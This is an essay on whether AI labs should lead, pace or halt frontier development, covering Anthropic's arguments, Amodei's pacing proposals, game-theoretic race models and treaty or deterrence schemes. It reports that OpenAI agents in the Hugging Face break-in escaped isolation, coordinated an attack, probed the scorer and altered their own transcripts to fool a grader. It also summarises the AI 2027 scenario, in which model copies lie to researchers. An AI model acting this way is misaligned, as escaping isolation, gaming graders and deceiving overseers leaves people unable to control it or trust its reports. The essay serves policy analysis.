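In *Core views*, Anthropic argued that a safety lab that doesn't build the most capable models would miss the problems that matter most, because some of the worst may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, and researchers need to see how they hold up as models grow. One example is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic also argued that renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because a lab has to build a model itself to study its internals and change its training.

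Anthropic wrote that if AI turns out to be uncontrollable, the company's job would be to show that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and to "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It expected convincing evidence to come only from large models.

These are good reasons for a careful lab to stay close to the frontier, but they don't show that it has to lead. In 2023, Anthropic worried that careful researchers would end up working on systems "far behind the frontier". A lab three months behind the leader could study nearly everything that the leader could.

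The case for leading depends more on what Amodei calls the race to the top, in which a lab tries to get its rivals to copy its precautions so that less depends on who wins. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. A lab that races to be first tries to protect the world by winning, which in the formula means raising p, its chance of winning. A race to the top instead lowers q, the risk from the rival's system.

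Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the interview with ChinaTalk, he added the threat of legislation, since one company's good behaviour gives regulators a reason to act against the others.

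The threat of legislation works only on companies that share a government. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he didn't think it could work between the United States and China, although he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. So the race to the top is weakest against China, the rival he most wants to stay ahead of.

Amodei's hiring story is also hard to check, because he names neither the practices nor the companies. A precaution that costs money is a better test of whether rivals follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block outputs related to biological weapons, and in some models they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei says some other companies have added classifiers and some haven't, and he worries that companies may remove them to save money. Anthropic's example may have encouraged some of the companies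 that added them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, likes the hiring effect but suspects that some candidates praise X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger complaint is that Anthropic runs two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and draws its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. He also points out that a lab can race to the top from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the method still works from behind, though less powerfully.

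He doesn't say how much less. In the hiring example, rivals responded because they were losing recruits, and a lab can attract recruits without having the best model. Having the best model probably helps, since ambitious researchers like to work on the strongest systems. But that is an argument for being a desirable employer and a weak reason to accelerate the whole field.

A leading lab might also have more influence on governments. Anthropic supported two state laws that require frontier developers to be more open about their safety practices, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and both passed. It has had less success in Washington. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that US policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation. Within three days of his call for pacing in September, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought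 regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Officials listen to market leaders, but they also know that those companies have the most to gain from rules that would preserve the current ranking.

### Staying careful under pressure

Anthropic showed restraint early on. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research and did not release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also kept most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field. But the company was then about a year old and had little business to protect. By September 2026 it was winning the commercial race, as Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). After two profitable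 quarters, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market.

Matuschak objects that *Core views* never discusses incentives. The organisation and its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and he thinks any claim that they would resist it needs a long justification. Amodei shares much of this worry. He expects the commercial race to make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of losing control, and he describes the money to be made from AI as a trap. He also lists AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, though he ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries other than China that have large data centres.

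His remedy, legislation that binds every company, is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If a careful lab needs a law to keep it careful, the fourth premise doesn't hold until that law exists, and a lab that races ahead before then is betting that the law will take effect in time.

Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. *Core views* supports this doubt, since it warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The evidence that ought to stop a lab could therefore be ambiguous and arrive late, when the lab has investors to satisfy and rivals close behind.

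### Every racer thinks it is the careful one

Anyone can use the four premises to argue that they should stay ahead. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have cast their own lab as the careful one. Governments do this too. Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety is letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes a passage from China's state-run Global Times that describes Amodei's proposals as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance.

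If three labs each believe they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong. A lab with only its own conviction to go on should put its chance of being right at about one in three, since the other two are just as convinced.

One reply is that some developers are more careful than others and that outsiders can measure the difference. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic also reports that, as of 2025, only three of China's 13 top labs had published any safety test results. The gap in compliance is too large to dismiss, even though an American agency ran the test and an American company chose to cite it. But the test measured resistance to misuse,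 and a model that refuses malicious requests may still pursue aims of its own.

These figures also don't help to rank the American labs, which use the same argument against one another. Amodei points to companies that have been negligent about their models sexualising children, and doubts that they would handle greater dangers well. That is fair evidence against the worst labs, but the best are much harder to tell apart. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, and says that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

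A lab that wants others to believe it is the careful one therefore needs someone else to judge it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised could do this if they saw enough. According to thezvi, by December 2026 both companies had let evaluators in but had not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

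## The case for building a lead and spending it on safety

A lab can extend its lead without speeding up if something slows its rivals. The middle position in the debate is to widen the lead through chip controls, tighter security and measures against distillation. The lab would then slow down to make AI safer, but by no more than its lead allows.

In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a longer lead helps only if the lab spends some of it on safety. If chip controls and better security doubled the range of possible leads over the hostile rival, from 0–12 months to 0–24, the best delay would rise from 2.4 months to about 5.1, and the expected value from 0.56 to 0.64. But if the lab didn't delay at all, the expected value would be 0.50 with either range, because the lab would be sure of finishing first and its system would still have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

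### Amodei's plan for pacing

The best-known version of this position is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the first of which was recursive self-improvement. Since roughly that summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

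His second reason was the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated it and published its findings in August. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were trying more to understand how the test's scorer worked than to steal the answers. They also altered the transcripts of their own activity to fool the automated grader, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative.

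Amodei was most alarmed by how the agents worked as a group, with some sacrificing themselves so that others could succeed. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The two reasons also explain why Amodei wants to spend the lead now. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes labs could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and they used the time for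 alignment.

His plan has three steps. The first would put outside evaluators inside every frontier lab to examine training methods as well as finished models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish what they found, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. Without these evaluators, no lab could be sure that another was keeping a promise to slow down.

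In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments might need to bring them together and exempt this cooperation from parts of antitrust law. One option is a series of checkpoints. When a model reached a given capability threshold, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further.

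The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that led the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their missiles. The newspaper's columnist objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

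Amodei thinks the democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because China may refuse or cheat. He therefore wants that lead to be "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need" (quoted in Qian). To widen it, he wants the democracies to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation.

The United States has done only part of this. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the Trump administration kept its controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China others, such as Nvidia's H200. It did not act more forcefully against smuggling through Southeast Asia or sanction Chinese companies that had systematically copied American models. Chinese companies could also rent remote access to the best American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

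Security may be the most urgent use of a lead, because theft could erase that lead overnight. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or copy the algorithms behind them. He adds that frontier labs aren't on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help. A lab that slows down to improve its security therefore gives up part of its lead but is less likely to lose the rest to theft.

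### The 60-to-90-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists them. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, not just of selling it. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that had passed certain capability thresholds if its safeguards hadn't kept up.

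The most specific of the five is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it in research on future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and he calls it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

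He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Control rods absorb some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, which keeps it from running away. The wait would interrupt the loop of recursive self-improvement after each new model and give people time to study it before it helps build anything.

The rule would matter more as the loop got faster. If a lab produced a new model once a year, it would lose the use of its best model for at most three months of that year. If it produced one every month, it would always be doing its research with a model about three generations old, which people would already have had three months to examine.

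Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Amodei says could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). That version exempts safety work. A law with the same exemption would tempt labs to label capabilities research as safety research, and much real work is useful for both. An evaluator inside the lab could check fairly easily which models the researchers were using, but would find it harder to tell what they were using them for.

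thezvi supports the principles but doubts that the first three would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game. Anthropic itself, he says, wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one. Amodei's answer to companies that comply only on paper is partly legal. He doesn't want compliance with the new law to protect a company from being sued for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

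### How many months the plan needs

Amodei would like an extra year or two for safety work. But he says that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he rules out slowing down by more than that lead. His plan therefore works only if the lead grows or China slows down too.

If Chinese labs couldn't copy American ones, the American lead might be almost as long as Amodei wants. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs closely. A lead of 13 months would cover the lower end of what Amodei wants. However, no government could stop all of the copying, since some of it happens through blog posts and conversations at parties. Anthropic's optimistic scenario has a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be enough, but only by 2028, and the dangerous swarm Amodei describes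 could arrive in 2027.

The waiting period would delay progress less than it first appears to. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. But labs would keep working with their older models during each wait, which is why Lifland forecast that the waits would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by only three and a half to five months. On that estimate, the present lead could cover the delay. However, the delay would also provide much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for, so the other principles would have to provide the rest.

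*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in 2025, imagines a lab with far less time. OpenBrain, an American company, finds evidence that the model doing most of its research is misaligned, while a Chinese project is only about two months behind. In one ending, the company carries on and humanity loses control. In the other, a committee of company leaders and officials votes to slow down. Researchers turn off the shared memory that copies of the model use to communicate, question the copies separately and catch them lying. They then shut the model down, return to an older one and build successors that reason in plain English that people can follow.

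OpenBrain can do this because the US president gives it computing power taken from its American competitors, raising its share of the world's supply from about a fifth to about half. The government therefore lengthens the company's lead while the company is using it up. AI 2027 doesn't recommend this as a plan. The scenario is an attempt to find the most likely way to keep control from a very bad starting point, and it ends with a handful of people holding enormous power.

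In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranks four plans by political will. Plan A needs a strong international agreement and allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the US government makes its labs' lead a top national-security priority, and the labs can spend one to three years on safety. In Plan C, the government helps little, but the leading company is two to nine months ahead of less careful companies and willingly spends much of that lead on safety. In Plan D, the leading company isn't willing to do so, and at most a few dozen worried employees do what they can with a small share of its computing power.

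Amodei's extra year or two would require Plan B, which depends on a government that wants it. The president calls fear of AI a hoax, so a careful lab has at best Plan C, which depends on the lab's own lead. That lead may be small, because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Export controls can widen Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek, but they don't slow a careless competitor in California. This is a strong reason for the middle position to include a domestic law.

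### Whether any lead would feel large enough

The plan depends on the United States eventually getting far enough ahead to slow down, and Qian doubts it ever will. Her contacts in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough, and she infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". One obvious way to enlarge the lead is to push American AI forward through recursive self-improvement. A country waiting until it felt safe enough to slow down could therefore speed up the process it had meant to control.

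Better measurements might not reassure people. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has consistently shown Chinese models well behind American ones, but Qian finds that people who accept this result then raise other worries. Some point to prominent researchers who have returned to China, although of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Others point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but China is short of advanced chips to power. Qian thinks the obstacle is mainly psychological, and that many Americans are still reacting to DeepSeek's release in January 2025 of a model that seemed to rival the best American ones.

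American politics gives her some support. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". That is roughly the lead Amodei proposes to spend. Trump has also said that the United States is ahead and stressed the importance of staying there, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). Neither man treats the lead as a reason to spend any of it on safety.

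Parrack argues instead that America's real advantage is in computing power, where it leads China by about nine to one, and that this advantage is worth years while the lead in research is worth months. The United States could then set a rule in advance, such as keeping the computing power it uses for AI research at twice China's level and devoting the rest to safety, security and putting existing AI to work. Such a rule would define how much is enough, which Qian's contacts couldn't do. But it may not reassure people who have already ignored one set of favourable numbers, and a worried government could raise the multiple from two to three.

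A fixed waiting period avoids more of the problem. Congress would have to feel secure enough to pass the law, but after that nobody would have to decide before each new model whether the country felt secure. Qian's objection is therefore most damaging to people who want to build the lead first and spend it on safety later. Amodei wants to do both at the same time, but he will find it hard to persuade a government that agrees with him only about building the lead.

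### Whether widening the lead provokes China

International-relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The Global Times passage that Alberto quotes suggests Beijing already sees Amodei's plan as aggressive.

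China can also retaliate. It supplies many of the components in American data centres, as well as rare earths used in precision-guided missiles and drones. NDTV reports that in 2025 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in which China guaranteed rare earth supplies in return for lower tariffs. Much tougher chip controls could end that truce and slow American data centres, which the controls were meant to keep ahead of China's.

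A columnist in The New Indian Express adds an argument based on the race model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to take advantage. The columnist thinks Amodei assumes this outcome in his essay and tries to prevent it by denying the follower chips. In the model, though, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. The columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

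A model with two players and four parameters is too simple to establish what China would do, and a follower without enough chips can't speed up much, whatever it believes. But the result suggests an easy addition to Amodei's plan. The United States could keep its chip controls and also give Chinese officials detailed evidence of what went wrong at Hugging Face. Evidence that a lab can lose control of its own agents would make racing look more dangerous to them, and the United States could share it without giving China the means to build a stronger model.

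There is also some evidence that the two countries can compete and cooperate at once. In September 2026, with American chip controls still in place, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The agreement is a small concession compared with a speed limit, and the controls were looser than those Amodei wants, so it doesn't show that China would accept both his controls and his limits. Looser controls wouldn't necessarily reduce competition either. When the United States was willing to sell H200 chips, China avoided them to develop its own industry.

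Anthropic replies that a larger lead makes China more willing to bargain. It might, if China believed an agreement would let it share in the benefits of AI. But if China expected the United States to keep widening the gap regardless of any agreement, it would have little reason to give up its best chance of catching up.

### Whether the lead would be spent at all

The plan also depends on labs slowing down when it is against their interests. Karpf observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a summary of his longer essay, that Amodei is very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation.

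Some of those evaluators may not be very independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also argues that the plan would create a cartel, because only established companies can afford heavy regulation. That is a fair worry about compulsory audits and risk assessments. It applies less to the waiting period if the law, like Anthropic's own rule, covers only models that advance the frontier, because a start-up two years behind the leaders wouldn't have to wait.

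Häggström complains that Anthropic is giving up far too little of its lead for safety. After the first essay, he compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when he should stop. After reading about the 14-day rule, he raised his figure of 50 to 85.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The company also says it has moved more than 100 employees from its core capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación. This is a real sacrifice, because those teams do the work that keeps a lab ahead. But Anthropic decided how large the sacrifice would be and supplied the figure itself, and outsiders can't tell how much faster its models would otherwise have improved.

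Amodei's better reply is that nobody should have to trust a lab to choose well. He calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI development, because it also covers those that won't cooperate. Such a law would bind Anthropic too. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that this only moves the problem, since Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would control it. Officials can be captured or mistaken, but they wouldn't be preparing to sell shares in the company whose models they were holding back.

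Until Congress acts, each lab decides for itself when safety is worth giving up some of its lead. Anthropic has said it will extend its six-week training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January 2027. It will judge that progress itself, even though it loses money by waiting.

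## The case for slowing down whatever rivals do, or for stopping together

Some people think a careful lab should give up far more than six weeks. Some of them think it should hold back even if no rival does. Others want every developer to stop at once, under an agreement that each side can check. Opponents often treat these as the same proposal and answer both by saying that China won't stop. That is a serious objection to holding back alone, but an agreed halt already requires China to stop. Opponents of an agreed halt have to show that no such agreement is possible, or that it would be bad even if it worked.

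### Whether AI is an arms race

Katja Grace thinks people who call AI an arms race are modeling it as the wrong game. Writing for AI Impacts in 2022, she compared three games between two players who each own ten units of wealth.

In the arms race, each player can spend one unit on weapons, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns. In the suicide race, building destroys everything that both players own. In the safety-or-suicide race, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and if it doesn't, the players are back in the arms race. These are one player's expected payoffs:

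| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice in the arms race and the worse one in the suicide race. In the middle game, each player does better by copying the other. Refraining is better by one unit if the rival refrains, and building is better by four if the rival builds.

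Which game the players are in depends on d, the chance that building destroys everything. A player who builds alone expects 9 − 20d, which is positive only when d is below 45%. A player whose rival is building expects −1 − 10d from building too and −10 from refraining, so building is the better choice until d reaches 90%. AI is therefore an arms race when d is below 45% and a suicide race when d is above 90%.

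Grace made up the payoffs in her game, including one that treats extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction were ten times as bad, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, while the upper one would stay at 90%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, has put the chance of human extinction above 10%, according to Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*. A player who accepted that figure and thought extinction ten times as bad as defeat would have no reason to build unless the rival was building.

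Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the fact that labs are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. She imagines several cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get one in first, but whether a city should join them depends on what is inside the horse.

Racing can also benefit the people doing it and no one else. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace wrote that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a lot.

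### When a lab should hold back alone

In these games, disaster has to be almost certain before a player should refrain no matter what the rival does. Grace makes another argument, which holds even when the danger is small, because safety research can help whoever wins.

In her example, an AI that its makers failed to align has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its resources into capabilities. The lab can do the same and have an even chance of winning, or put everything into safety and certainly lose. Half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. The lab does best by giving up the race, because a system from the rival with half the benefit of that work is better than an unsafe system from either of them.

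The earlier formula left this out because it held the rival's risk, q, fixed. Suppose that in the worked example the lab drops out and its published research halves q. A win by the domestic rival is then worth 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68, slightly more than the 0.65 the lab could get from its best delay. A win by the hostile rival is worth 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, far below the 0.56 the lab could get by staying in the race.

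The case for dropping out is therefore strongest when the rival would adopt the lab's methods and use the technology decently. It also depends on the lab being able to do equally good safety research away from the frontier, which Anthropic denies is possible.

Restraint may spread without an agreement. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning, although nobody organised a common policy on it, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. These cases show that countries don't always develop a valuable technology as fast as they can. But no government feared that a neighbour would use cloning to conquer it, so these cases are weak evidence about a technology that governments expect to decide wars.

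### The staff who left

A few employees have withdrawn from the work individually. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In his resignation post, which Harici reproduces, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

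According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he gave up money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

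This is good evidence of what people inside the labs believe, but not of wrongdoing. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" for that reason. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he was only repeating in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

Coxon prefers agreements to restraint by a single lab. According to Harici, Coxon thinks the Hugging Face break-in made pacing agreements between American labs more feasible, and he would consider a temporary moratorium on more capable models. He told the BBC that a global race may be unavoidable unless the United States and China coordinate, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka çalışanları hızlı ilerlemeden korkuyor*. These remedies are broad, and Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened the public without telling people what to do.

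Resigning has the same weakness as one lab slowing down alone. If the people who worry most leave, those who worry less will do the work. Coxon did urge other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). A large enough exodus would slow a lab directly, though one departure hardly could.

It can still change the public debate. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, and two days after that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Mrinank Sharma, who had led work on safeguards at Anthropic, caused much less alarm when he resigned in February. He had warned of many connected crises, including AI, and he left before the break-in at Hugging Face.

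### A halt that binds everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt because it thinks the world is in something very close to Grace's suicide race. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, want what its makers intend. If they are right, a careful lab would fail too, so being more careful than its rivals would give it no reason to go first.

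On this view, a lab should refrain from building whatever its rivals do, but refraining alone achieves almost nothing. In the suicide race, a player who refrains while the rival builds gets −10 instead of −11, because it avoids the cost of building but is still destroyed. MIRI therefore works towards a treaty. It has drafted one that sets a numerical limit on training compute, and it studies how countries could check that others were complying. It wants the halt to cover every country and to last until people can build superintelligence safely, however long that takes.

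PauseAI, a campaign group, also wants a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes its response to the question "what about China?". PauseAI says it is mainly asking for an international pause, under a treaty that China would have to sign. It argues that China should want the treaty too, if it guaranteed that other nations would stop and could be adequately enforced. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, calls PauseAI the most extreme organisation of its kind and says that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one.

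PauseAI's answer depends on how sure each side needs to be that the other has stopped. In Grace's middle game, refraining gains one unit if the rival also refrains and loses four if it doesn't, so a player should refrain only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will too. If the chance of disaster were 70% instead of 50%, refraining would gain five units or lose two, and 29% confidence would be enough. A government should therefore need less proof the more dangerous it thinks AI is, and one that thinks the danger is small may want more proof than any inspector can provide.

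### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to persuade governments without claiming that AI is likely to escape control. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should expect the race to end badly.

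The earliest danger is war. To gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrence, since a country that could still destroy American cities would not be at America's mercy. China and Russia would therefore have reason to attack an American project before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small.

Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to avoid this. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or the rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because keeping Chinese spies out would stop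 China from keeping up by stealing and so give it more reason to attack.

If the project survives, Katzke and Futerman argue that only a sudden leap in capability would give the winner a decisive advantage, because rivals would notice a gradual lead and catch up or intervene. But a sudden leap also leaves the least time to develop new methods of control, and a system that could defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of.

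If the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, which would make a coup much easier. A project built quickly and in secret would also have had little democratic oversight, so the race could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) builds on this argument and warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise think that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

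Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to race. Their payoff table seems to have two entries swapped, because as printed it would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that raced. With the entries corrected, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, whereas the threshold in Grace's middle game was four in five. Both sets of payoffs are invented, so little besides the choice of numbers supports the claim that inspection could be "far from perfect".

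Another of their examples shows how a rational state could still decide to build. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To change its mind, a treaty would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10%.

The argument also works only against people who hold both original assumptions. An official who wants the world to run on American technology isn't counting on a decisive military advantage, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The argument is harder for Amodei to avoid. Katzke and Futerman quote his 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

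Verification is a more serious problem. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about it because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would be separate from the ordinary economy. But the New Indian Express columnist's objection about data centres applies here too. The separation has also become less clear since Katzke and Futerman wrote, because the models Anthropic sells now write most of the company's code. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

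### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they don't believe states will trust one another to stop. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call a voluntary moratorium toothless, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would fear the other's secret work. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for AI, which they expect China to resist. They think threats of sabotage will restrain the United States and China, in a stand-off they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

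A state close to dominance in AI threatens its rivals whether or not it can control its system, because it may use a controlled system against them and an uncontrolled one endangers everyone. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it finishes. They might start by spying on it, then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data, or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, with wider hostilities as the last step.

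The attacker has most of the advantages. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could interfere during construction. A state that expected these problems would have little reason to start building.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this stand-off, but that they need to maintain it. Each side should make clear in advance how it would respond to a dangerous project, build its data centres far from cities and keep chips away from terrorists. The threat of attack would also give countries a reason to let inspectors in, so that rivals could distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues want the stand-off to postpone superintelligence while countries develop better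 ways of checking on one another, but they don't expect it to last for decades.

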